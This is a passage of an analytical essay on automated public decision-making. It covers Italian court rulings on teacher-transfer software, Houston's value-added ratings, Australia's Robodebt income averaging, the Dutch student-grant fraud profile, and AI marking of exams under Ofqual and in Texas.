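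The Lazio court's reasoning would require officials to handle the following year's transfers, with software as an aid, while the higher court's would let the ministry keep the software and spend the money on documentation, testing and checks. The second approach seems the better use of staff for tens of thousands of applications with fixed criteria. An official who compares preferences and points by hand is likely to make more mistakes than a correct program and has no special insight to contribute.

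The higher court was less cautious about automating discretionary decisions. In April 2019 it said that software can't exercise discretion, so the authority must make all the choices when it designs the tool and provide a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely. In December it saw no reason to limit automation to decisions without discretion, as German federal law does. Primerano supports the Italian position because he thinks the authority exercises its discretion in advance when it designs the algorithm.

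His account works for a transfer rule that gives six points to a teacher with a young child, because officials can debate and publish the number. It works less well for a teacher who asks to stay in Bari because she cares for a neighbour who isn't a relative. If the form's designers didn't think of her situation, nobody has exercised discretion over it, in advance or later. Courts seem to have recognised this problem more recently. Primerano cites a Lazio ruling of February 2026 to support the view that authorities can't delegate a decision completely to an automated system, particularly when the decision requires evaluation.

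### The three conditions

The December judgment sets out three principles for automated decisions: knowability, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination. The court derived them mainly from the GDPR. Because that regulation didn't apply until 2018, two years after the disputed transfers, the court used it as evidence of general principles of European law.

**Knowability** means that people can find out that an automated process is making a decision about them and receive meaningful information about its logic. The Consiglio di Stato based this on the GDPR's rules on information and access, and on the right to good administration in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That right includes a hearing before an adverse decision, access to one's file, and reasons for the decision. The judgment cites it as Article 42 of the Charter, but *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico* (Laviola, 2020) correctly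 cites Article 41.

To meet the condition, an authority has to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priority it gives to each factor. For the Bari teachers, the ministry would have had to explain the order of the phases and what happened to someone who accepted a post in phase B. It could have done this in a page of text before anyone applied. The authority must also tell people that it uses software, and Galetta and Pinotti estimate that most Italian authorities that automate decisions don't.

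**Non-exclusivity** means that an algorithm must not make the decision alone. The court took this principle from Article 22 of the GDPR and also cited *Loomis*, an American case about algorithms in criminal justice. The process must include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" the automatic decision, and the authority with the legal power to decide must remain responsible for the result.

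This is hard to reconcile with the court's own praise for software that leads directly to the final decision. The word "capable" may resolve the conflict. An official who can stop the program and correct its output is capable of refuting a transfer, even if she never opens the file. But on that reading, the condition protects teachers very little.

Laviola criticises the court for leaving out the exceptions in Article 22. If the court had asked which exception the ministry relied on, it would have had to decide whether the 2015 law authorised full automation and contained adequate safeguards. Future authorities would then have known whether they needed a new statute or a human reviewer.

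Primerano tries to avoid the difficulty by arguing that a public decision isn't, strictly speaking, based solely on automated processing, because people play a decisive role in the administrative procedure that produces it. This doesn't fit the teachers' cases, in which people wrote the rules and published the lists but no one considered whether a particular teacher should go to Milan.

A ministry could take the condition seriously without having officials read every file. Before publishing the results, it could have the computer list every teacher who got a worse placement than someone ranked below her on the same list. Officials could then examine those cases and correct the ones for which they found no lawful reason. This check would have caught the cases behind the complaints from Bari, and it directs officials' attention to where the software is most likely to have gone wrong.

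**Non-discrimination** comes from Recital 71 of the GDPR. An authority must take the same precautions against bad data and error that the CJEU now requires in any law authorising full automation. It must also prevent discriminatory effects based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. The Consiglio di Stato treated this as a separate requirement because an algorithm can discriminate even when people fully understand how it works. If the input data cause the discrimination, the authority should correct the data.

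The unequal treatment the court identified in the 2016 transfers came from the transfer rules, not from biased data. Teachers in support posts had to stay in that type of post for five years, and the ministry did not exempt them for the extraordinary transfers. Other teachers were exempt from their own three-year restriction, and the court found this difference unreasonable. Even a program without errors would have excluded the support teachers, so an authority that tests only its data and code for discrimination can miss the most obvious source, the rules themselves.

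### Which judge hears the case

In 2023 another teacher, a substitute, asked the Lazio court to review the ministry's software, which had assigned her a much less desirable place than those she preferred. She challenged both the algorithm and the ministerial order, which didn't explain how the program worked. The higher court had called software an administrative act, so she had good reason to expect a ruling on the algorithm.

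Instead, the court held in decision 8384/2023 that it lacked jurisdiction. According to Marongiu, it reasoned that the ministry had acted as a private employer when it allotted the substitute posts. The algorithm was therefore an employer's act under private law, and disputes about it belonged before a labour judge in the ordinary courts. Jurisdiction depends on the kind of power the authority exercises, whether it uses software or paper.

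A 2017 ruling by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, sets out which court hears a teacher's case. She must go to the administrative court if she wants a general administrative rule annulled and would gain a better position only as a result, and to the ordinary court if she asks the judge to recognise her own right to a position.

| | Administrative court | Ordinary court |
|---|---|---|
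| What the teacher challenges | A general rule or the procedure as a whole | The way the ministry treated her own position |
| What she asks for | Annulment of the rule or procedure | Her post, lost pay or ranking points |
| Example | The Bari teachers hired in 2015 | A substitute teacher in Rome in 2022 |
| Time from placement to final decision in the example | About three and a half years | About ten weeks |

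The line is harder to apply than the table suggests. A teacher who says "the program skipped me" is complaining about her own position, but the program skipped her because of a rule that applies to everyone. Marongiu notes that two court systems may therefore review the same algorithm and treat its effects differently. *La vexata quaestio delle graduatorie di istituto tra procedure selettive* (Navilli, 2023) also traces a two-decade debate among lawyers about which judge should hear disputes over school-level staff rankings.

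The leading judgment of April 2019 remains important for its ruling on software, but it is poor authority for the claim that every dispute about teacher placements belongs before administrative judges. The Consiglio di Stato didn't examine whether the Bari teachers had gone to the right court, because the lower court had decided the merits and the ministry hadn't raised the issue on appeal.

In the Rome case in the table, the Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 1463/2023* (2023), a labour judge ruled on how software had assigned a substitute teaching post. A mathematics and science teacher was 259th on the provincial list for substitutes, with 123 points. Her first choice was a school where the ministry had reserved a post for the winner of a competition. When the competition wasn't finished in time, the ministry released the post for a substitute. The software gave it to a teacher in 2,039th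 place, who had 54 points.

This happened because the program did not go back to teachers it had skipped. In each round it offered vacancies to teachers in order of rank, skipping those who had listed none of the available places. When new vacancies appeared in a later round, it continued from the last teacher it had appointed. The mathematics teacher had received no offer in the earlier round because her chosen post wasn't yet free, and by the time it was, the program had already gone past her.

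The judge held that the ministry should have started again from the top. He awarded her about €21,000 for nine months' lost salary and related payments, plus the 12 ranking points she would have earned by working that year. Without the points, she would have started the next year's competition behind people she should have been ahead of. She had withdrawn her request for the post, so the other teacher could keep it and didn't have to take part in the case.

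The speed of this judgment isn't good evidence of how quickly labour courts usually decide, because the ministry raised only a procedural objection and didn't dispute her account of the program or her calculation of the damages. It could have offered a serious defence, since Italian courts have disagreed about the ministerial order that governs these appointments. On one reading, the software followed the order correctly, and a teacher who limits her choices accepts the risk that the search will move past her. The apparent programming error may therefore be a disputed interpretation of the law that the ministry applied nationwide.

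The labour judge compensated one teacher but didn't require the ministry to change the program. A teacher ranked 300th whom the program had skipped in the same way would have had to bring her own case. The administrative route is slower, but an administrative judge who annuls a general rule removes it for everyone. A teacher who needs a salary by September will still usually be better off before the labour judge.

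The ministry must still explain itself when cases move to the ordinary courts. In the Tribunale di Bari's *sentenza del 30.05.2023, n. 1565* (2023), a labour judge held that a transfer procedure isn't lawful merely because the ministry has entrusted it to an artificial intelligence system. The system must be shown to have worked according to criteria that respect the general principles of administrative action. Marongiu adds that a public employer, unlike a private one, must still act impartially and give reasons. He therefore doubts that it could lawfully assign teachers with a machine-learning system whose results no one can explain.

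### Value-added scores in Houston

Teachers in Houston, Texas, challenged software that rated their work using value-added scores, which a vendor calculated by a secret method. A value-added score estimates how much a teacher has contributed to her pupils' test results, usually by comparing those results with the ones a statistical model predicted.

Secrecy does more damage with ratings than it did with the transfers in Italy. The teachers in Bari and Rome could see that something was wrong because the lists showed people with fewer points in better posts. A teacher who receives a rating cannot make that comparison. Suppose a model predicts that a class will average 60 in mathematics and the class averages 58. The teacher's score is negative, but that reflects badly on her teaching only if the prediction was sound. To judge that, she would need to know which earlier tests the model used,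 how it treated pupils who joined in March, and how uncertain the prediction was. If the margin of error is five points, a shortfall of two is almost no evidence about her teaching.

The Italian rule on suppliers would give a teacher in this position access to the method, and the duty to translate the formula would help her understand it, but neither would be enough to correct her score. The Rome judge could compare 123 points with 54 and see who should have had the post, but no list shows a teacher's true contribution. The teacher could prove that the vendor had used the wrong pupils' results. If the data were right, however, she would have to argue that the model measured teaching poorly, and she would need a statistician as well as a lawyer, and probably the results of many other teachers' classes.

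## Automatic debts in Australia and fraud checks on Dutch students

Payslips can usually settle whether someone owes money to a benefits office, whereas no document shows how much a Houston teacher contributed to her pupils' test results. Yet under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people without first obtaining their payslips. The Dutch student finance agency discriminated even though it sent people to investigate suspected misuse of grants.

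### What officials checked before 2015

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax data for years. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office, and people on benefits report their income every fortnight. When the two didn't match, an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to provide details. The department could claim a debt only after these checks. Officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment.

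This account of Robodebt comes from the overview chapter by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved fully online in September 2016. The department still compared the income people had reported with their tax data, but it dropped most of the inquiry that used to follow. Instead, it asked people to explain any difference on a website. If they didn't reply or couldn't show what they had earned, it calculated a debt from the tax data.

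The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the same number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this one. The savings depended on using few staff. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

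### How averaging created a debt

Australian law sets benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only an annual total. The software used income averaging, which meant dividing the total by the number of fortnights in the period the employer had stated and treating the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and spends the next six months on benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer has listed her period of employment as the whole financial year, July to June. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

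| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which makes A$5,720. She owes nothing.

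If her employer had entered the correct dates, the software would have put all her earnings in the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Suppose a second woman earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year and concealed it while on benefit from January to June. Her tax record would show the same A$26,000, but her A$5,200 debt would be real, so the annual total alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

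Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that it reflected what she earned. Under Robodebt, even an honest answer could lead to a false debt. The website showed people their employer's name and their earnings for the stated period and asked them to confirm both. The first woman would have confirmed the A$26,000, because it was correct for the year. Nobody warned her that the software would spread it over the months when she was out of work.

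The department's best defence was that it used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to provide the real figures. One of the government's in-house lawyers advised in 2017 that this was lawful, without citing any statute or case. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before. People who received a letter might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging, almost 100,000 people in all.

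The argument also fails because not answering a letter doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department had made recipients disprove debts that it should have had to prove, much as the court in Gothenburg left Kronblad to prove how the city had allotted school places.

### A student's debt and an officer's review

Deanna Amato received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a benefit for students, between April and June 2012. In March 2018 the government demanded A$3,215.38 from her, a debt of A$2,924.28 plus a penalty. The debt alone was more than the benefit she had received, because the calculation included a fortnight in which she hadn't received any. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) gives her side of the case, but relies largely on facts that both sides had agreed.

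The demand went to an old address, and she didn't answer the department's calls. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, but she didn't find out until the following January.

When she contacted the department, an officer checked her file, noticed the extra fortnight and reduced the total to A$2,754.82, but did not change the averaging. After she sued, the department finally used its powers to get information from her employer and bank, and in August 2019 it told her she owed nothing.

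A person did review Amato's debt and even found an error, but the officer was checking whether the department had applied its method correctly, and the method itself was wrong. The government later admitted that it had disregarded the income she had reported for each fortnight, which was the most relevant evidence it had. In the 2015 trials, staff handled cases by hand but also relied on the tax data when people didn't respond. The woman with A$26,000 would have faced the same false debt if an officer had calculated it by hand.

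Automation therefore only partly explains Robodebt. The calculation required no discretion, so a test that reserves discretionary decisions for people would have made the decision look suitable for software. Officials used to inquire into the facts, but the department had decided it couldn't afford to do this on such a scale, and software allowed it to send out the demands without that inquiry.

### Why the scheme survived successful appeals

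People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, although the department's documents made it almost impossible to work out how it had calculated them. Some still won because tribunal members held that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging in all the others. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem were unlikely to hear of them.

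The department could limit the effect of a court case in a similar way. In early 2019, when a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish it. The department recalculated her debt as zero instead of defending the method and receiving a ruling, hoping this would end the case. This was a success for Masterton, but it left everyone else without a judgment.

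Outside supervision failed as well. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics for years.

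The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains a part of this failure that software errors can't. The investigation concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, and it didn't refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. Any safeguard that relies on an agency to describe its own system honestly could have failed in the same way.

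### Refunds and the Royal Commission

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop claiming debts based on averaged data alone. Eight days later, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid, along with the penalty and the seizure of her refund. Both sides had agreed to the orders, so the government never defended averaging at a trial, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). The court also awarded her A$92.06 in interest, according to Mondaq's *Robodebt a government automated debt recovery system is unlawful*.

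A class action had begun on the day of the government's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for repayment. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

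The refunds covered every debt that rested even partly on averaging, so they presumably also went to some people who had been overpaid. That was a reasonable consequence of ending the scheme, because the government could not reliably identify those people without the inquiries it had skipped. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the recovered debts would have been too small to justify the cost of collecting them if the department had seen payslips.

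In its final report of July 2023, the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and criticised the attempt to reduce, and preferably eliminate, officials' involvement. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's view that an automated system should have "human agency at its centre". This is too vague to be a design rule, since a person was involved when the officer reduced Amato's debt by one fortnight.

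The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation, with a clear way to seek review and plain explanations of how each system works. It said agencies should let independent experts examine their algorithms and the rules written into them. It also wanted a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Publishing the rules would have helped, because any accountant would have seen the error in dividing annual income by 26. But Australia's main umbrella body for welfare organisations had explained the problem to the responsible minister in December 2016, and the government continued averaging for almost three more years. It could also have ignored an auditor who could only write reports, so the new body would also need the power to suspend a system or bring a test case.

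### Australian federal law in 2026

The government accepted the recommendations or agreed to them in principle, but promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body for automation, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework. The Russian news report *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) notes that the government hadn't yet decided which systems the rules would cover, what explanations people would receive, how they could appeal or who would enforce the rules.

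On 5 November there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency report. Independent MP Kate Chaney had introduced her own bill in September, and the House of Representatives was still considering it. The bill would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain the grounds and guarantee a right to request a review.

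Agencies often don't reveal whether they automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information commissioner's office examined 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

A recent dispute over care for older people shows why a framework would have to define the human role precisely. Since November 2025, assessors have had to use a tool that assigns each person a funding category. They collect the information, but they can't override the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened ended up in a lower category. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed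 it by July.

A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would originally have let computer systems make decisions that require discretion or evaluation. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed the bill in August amid denials about automation. In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some automated penalties for benefit recipients, more than two years after it began suspending them because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. The department pointed to IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates objected that the government hadn't shown how it had fixed the problems, Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*.

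Carney concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. The better protection helps people who complain, but Robodebt did most of its damage to people who never appealed.

### How the Dutch agency chose whom to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant than those who live at home. A student can cheat by registering at a friend's address while still living with her parents. The student finance agency, DUO, therefore sent inspectors to some students' registered addresses.

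DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to check for fraud. According to Algorithm Audit, which examined the system for DUO, the three factors were type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The score followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that vocational students received a higher risk score than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than students at research universities.

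Distance from the parents' home is an understandable clue, because a student who claims to rent a room two streets from her parents may still be living with them. But it can also put honest students under suspicion. A student from a big city may rent a room near her family because her college is there, while a student from a village has to move 80 kilometres to attend university. If more families with a migration background live in the big city, a rule about distance will select more of their children.

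The case for using education type was much weaker. DUO's internal investigation found too little statistical connection between type of education and misuse of the grant to justify the criterion. Only a few people at DUO knew how the profile had been created and what it was based on, according to a report by the consultancy PwC. DUO stopped using the profile in June 2023, after journalists reported that lawyers had noticed that their clients accused of this fraud often had a migration background.

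On 1 March 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the cabinet for indirect discrimination, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024). Neutral-looking criteria such as distance can cause this unintentionally. The investigations had found no direct discrimination, which would have meant selecting students because of their background. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the profile was discriminatory and that DUO's use of personal data for it was therefore unlawful.

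A student would probably have found it hard to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, because human inspectors made visits and gathered evidence before DUO decided whether she had misused her grant. DUO still had to follow the rules on discrimination, which apply whether software or a person makes the final decision.

### Unequal checks before and after the score

Even a perfectly fair inspector can't correct an unfair selection. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 students with the higher grant, and 50 in each group are cheating. The agency sends inspectors who make no mistakes to 400 students from the first group and 100 from the second, and its selection within each group is no better than chance.

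The inspectors will catch about 20 students in the first group and five in the second. Four-fifths of the offenders in the agency's files will then come from the first group, although both groups cheat equally often. If officials use those files to update the profile, the first group will look even more suspicious. The inspectors will also have visited 380 honest students at home in the first group, compared with 95 in the second. They can clear these students but can't undo the visits, and they will miss the 45 cheats in the second group who weren't selected.

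The imbalances probably came from staff decisions as well as the software. According to the Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, DUO first used the three factors to select students for home visits, and staff then selected students by hand. An official summary of the audit, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, identifies the criteria for manually selecting students registered near their parents as the likely cause of one of the imbalances. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk profile would predict.

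These early studies had no data on individual students' backgrounds. When the national statistics office supplied it in 2024, the imbalance appeared stronger than PwC's work had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits, according to the Ministerie van OCW's note *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC) over de discriminerende vooringenomenheid*. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when their risk score was low.

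The score can't explain that last difference, so the way staff chose among students with similar scores probably contributed to it. The figures don't show whether prejudice, the manual criteria or something else was responsible. But they contradict the idea that staff were correcting a biased program, and staff may have made its effects worse.

The Australian agency needed people to check individual debts, while DUO needed them to check its selection profile. An Australian officer could have stopped a false debt by asking an employer for a few payslips, because the error was in the individual calculation. Sending a second inspector to a Dutch student's home would have achieved much less. DUO could instead have inspected a random sample of students each year and compared their rate of misuse with that of the students its profile selected. If the profile found hardly more misuse than random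 selection, there was no reason to keep it. With data from the statistics office, DUO could also have checked whether certain groups received more visits than their rate of misuse justified.

Information from Amato's employer and bank was enough to disprove her debt, and a Dutch student could try to show that she lived at her registered address. But the student couldn't have learned from her own file that the agency visited students like her more often than others.

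## Machine marking of school exams in England and Texas

The Dutch student finance agency could have tested its risk profile against a random sample of students. Texas does a similar check on the software that scores its school tests, in which people independently score a random tenth of the written answers. In spring 2024, software alone scored about 72 per cent of the 9.7 million answers in the state's reading and writing tests. An English exam board that let software alone mark answers would break the regulator's rules.

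### How an engine arrives at a mark

The simplest marking programs apply a rule that people wrote. If the right answer is "oxygen", the program gives a mark to everyone who wrote it, and an examiner decides in advance whether to accept "oxigen" or "O₂". This method doesn't work for essays, because nobody can list all the good ones beforehand.

Joanna Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, compares four kinds of engine that can mark longer answers. The oldest kind measures features of the text that its designers have chosen, such as spelling, vocabulary or length. The designers supply essays that people have already marked, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that bring the engine's marks closest to the human ones. Suppose the result is:

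mark = 1 + 0.01 × words − 0.2 × spelling mistakes

A 200-word essay with three mistakes gets 2.4, which rounds to 2. Anyone who reads the formula can see that another 60 correctly spelled words, whatever they were, would raise the mark to 3. Real marking engines may use over a thousand features, but an expert can still work out what each one contributes.

The second kind is a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers. Its designers don't choose which features of an essay it uses. Training adjusts the numbers, possibly millions of them, until the program's marks resemble those given by human markers. Even the designers can't then tell which qualities of an essay the numbers represent.

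The third kind uses a language model that has already learned to predict words from vast amounts of text. Developers train it further on marked answers, which is called fine-tuning. The fourth kind uses a general language model such as GPT-4 without this step. Developers give it the mark scheme, the student's answer and an instruction to produce a mark. This approach is attractive to exam boards because one system could mark every subject.

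| | Feature-based | Neural network trained on marked answers | Fine-tuned language model | Language model with a mark scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can trace how it produced a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Its builders know all the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the marked answers | No |
| It may copy bias from human markers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
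| It may bring in bias from other text | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Language models can give different outputs for the same input because they generate text partly at random. A setting reduces this randomness, but Williamson cites research in which outputs still differed at the lowest setting. He also cites a marking study in which lowering it made some models less consistent. The companies that own the models also change them without notice, so an exam board that used one in June might be unable to reproduce a mark when a student challenged it in September.

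Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the evidence a student is allowed to submit. If nobody can trace how a marking engine works, the exam board can't tell without further investigation whether the engine ignored the second half of an essay. Asking a language model to justify its mark doesn't solve this, because the justification may not describe how the model produced the mark.

### Why agreement with examiners isn't enough

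Developers usually judge an engine by how often it gives the same mark as a person. But a mark is valid only if it reflects the knowledge and skill the exam is meant to measure. The formula above might agree quite well with examiners who rewarded good arguments, because students who argue well often write more and spell better. Once students found out that length counts, they could write more without arguing better, and the formula would no longer agree with the examiners.

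Trials can miss this if the students taking part don't know that software will mark them. Williamson also reports tests in which engines built on BERT, a Google language model, were more likely than an older feature-based engine to give undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense in complex language. Few examiners would reward an essay with its words in random order, but a trial using only ordinary essays wouldn't reveal that an engine might do so.

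A high rate of agreement can also hide which students get the wrong marks. Suppose second-language writers wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and an engine matches the examiners on 910 of the 1,000. The agreement rate is 91 per cent however the 90 mismatches are distributed. If they are spread evenly, about nine second-language writers are affected, some favourably. But the engine could instead give 60 second-language writers a mark too few and make its other 30 errors on other students' essays.

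A 2024 experiment by Johnson and Zhang, cited by Williamson, provides some evidence of this risk. They found that GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score. They gave the model no marked examples, and newer models may mark better, so the result is poor evidence of how accurate current systems are, but it does show why developers should compare marks for different groups of students.

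Human marks also have faults. If examiners undervalue unconventional essays, an engine that always gives the same marks as they do will undervalue those essays too. Some developers claim only that their engines predict the mark an examiner would have given, while others claim that their engines improve on examiners. Agreement with examiners supports the first claim, but it can't show that an engine marks better than they do.

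### England's requirement of a human marker

In September 2023 Ofqual told awarding organisations that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. According to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, the rule follows from the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The rule also applies when a school or college marks the work itself.

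Read literally, this definition would also exclude a machine that marks multiple-choice papers. Ofqual avoids this by not treating computer marking as AI if human experts set the criteria and the system can't go beyond them. Williamson gives a better reason for the distinction. In a multiple-choice exam, experts use their academic judgement when they write the question and choose the correct answer, and anyone who can read the answer sheet can then mark the paper. Much of the judgement needed to mark an essay can only be made after the student has written it.

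Feature-based engines are hard to place in this scheme. After training, the formula above is as fixed as an answer key, but its deduction of 0.2 marks for a spelling mistake came from old essays rather than an examiner's decision. The engine probably counts as AI under Ofqual's wording, although Ofqual describes AI as "adaptive" and this program no longer changes. A clearer test would be whether an examiner had approved the criteria and could apply them to the answer without the engine.

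The word "sole" is also unclear. If software marked every essay and an examiner read one in ten, software would be the sole marker for most students but not for the exam as a whole. Williamson's paper says that AI can't be the primary marker either, but leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires.

Ofqual published a new version of its AI policy on 16 July 2026. According to its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, "our regulatory approach remains the same". However, the policy page's record of changes shows that the published aims now put more emphasis on innovation and economic growth. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* observes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM is adding AI marking to the platform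 it sells, so it would benefit from looser rules.

Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI wasn't ready to mark alone because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). In a blog post that month, Ofqual (2026) called AI "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that Bauckham's prepared remarks for a speech that summer acknowledged that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system, but warned that it could go beyond the rules people had set in unexpected cases.

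Mistakes may become rarer as the software improves, so the difficulty of challenging a mark is the more lasting objection. That objection doesn't apply to every challenge. A student who thinks her essay deserved a higher mark can ask for an examiner to mark it again, and the examiner doesn't need to know how the engine reached its result. This wasn't possible in 2020, when there were no exam papers to re-mark.

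The objection is much stronger when a mistake may affect other students. If an examiner has been too harsh, the exam board can check the other scripts she marked, but if an engine gives one essay an absurd mark and nobody can find out why, the board doesn't know which other essays to check. Williamson asks whether people would then have to re-mark all the essays. A board that had stopped using most of its examiners to save money could hardly do that before results day.

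### How Texas divides the work

Texas tests its pupils with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A redesign introduced six to seven times as many questions that require written answers, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, because an automated engine would do most of the scoring. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal) reports that officials estimated using only human scorers would cost an extra US$15–20 million a year. That estimate is for the redesigned test, so the state avoided an increase rather than saving that much from its old budget.

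The Tribune reports that the engine's developers started with 3,000 answers that humans had scored in two rounds. The Texas Education Agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, says the engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and other signs of writing quality, along with features related to meaning. The engine combines two models for each question. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing and has testified for the state in court, objects to the idea that officials paste answers into ChatGPT. The technical report supports him, since it describes an engine much closer to a feature-based scoring system than to a chatbot.

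The contractor first trained the engine on answers from earlier trials. During the spring 2024 tests, it retrained the engine on new answers that people had scored, then used it to score everything again. The retraining allowed the scoring to reflect how pupils were answering that year's questions.

The system sends an answer to a human scorer for any of three reasons:

- it belongs to a random sample of about 10 per cent
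- it looks unusual, for example because it contains many words that weren't in the training answers
- it is among the roughly 10 per cent for which the engine's score seems least likely to match a person's

The scorers don't see the engine's result, and their score always replaces it. People scored about 28 per cent of the answers in spring 2024, though the share varied from 24 to 38 per cent depending on the question. The overall share exceeded the planned 25 per cent partly because the original and retrained versions of the engine each picked out answers for review.

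The Texas report confirms that the engine performed badly on uncertain cases, so sending them to people seems sensible. But Williamson warns that answers are then marked by either the engine or a person, and the two may apply slightly different criteria in practice. If the engine confidently scores an answer at two points, the pupil gets two points, even if a person would have thought it deserved more.

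Texas's scoring engine had to pass three statistical tests. One allowed its rate of exact agreement with human scorers to be up to 5.25 percentage points lower than the rate between two human scorers. The engine passed on every question in the random sample. The Texas Education Agency had promised in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) that the engine would agree with human scorers as often as they agreed with each other, so the test was a little more lenient than the agency's public description.

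The comparison also left out answers that software or people had classified as blank, copied, too short or otherwise unsuitable for normal scoring. The engine gives some of these a zero without sending them to a person. Among third-graders, who are usually eight or nine, 9.6 per cent of essays (about 34,000) got a zero for containing eight words or fewer, and another 5.4 per cent (about 19,000) for mostly copying the reading passage or instructions.

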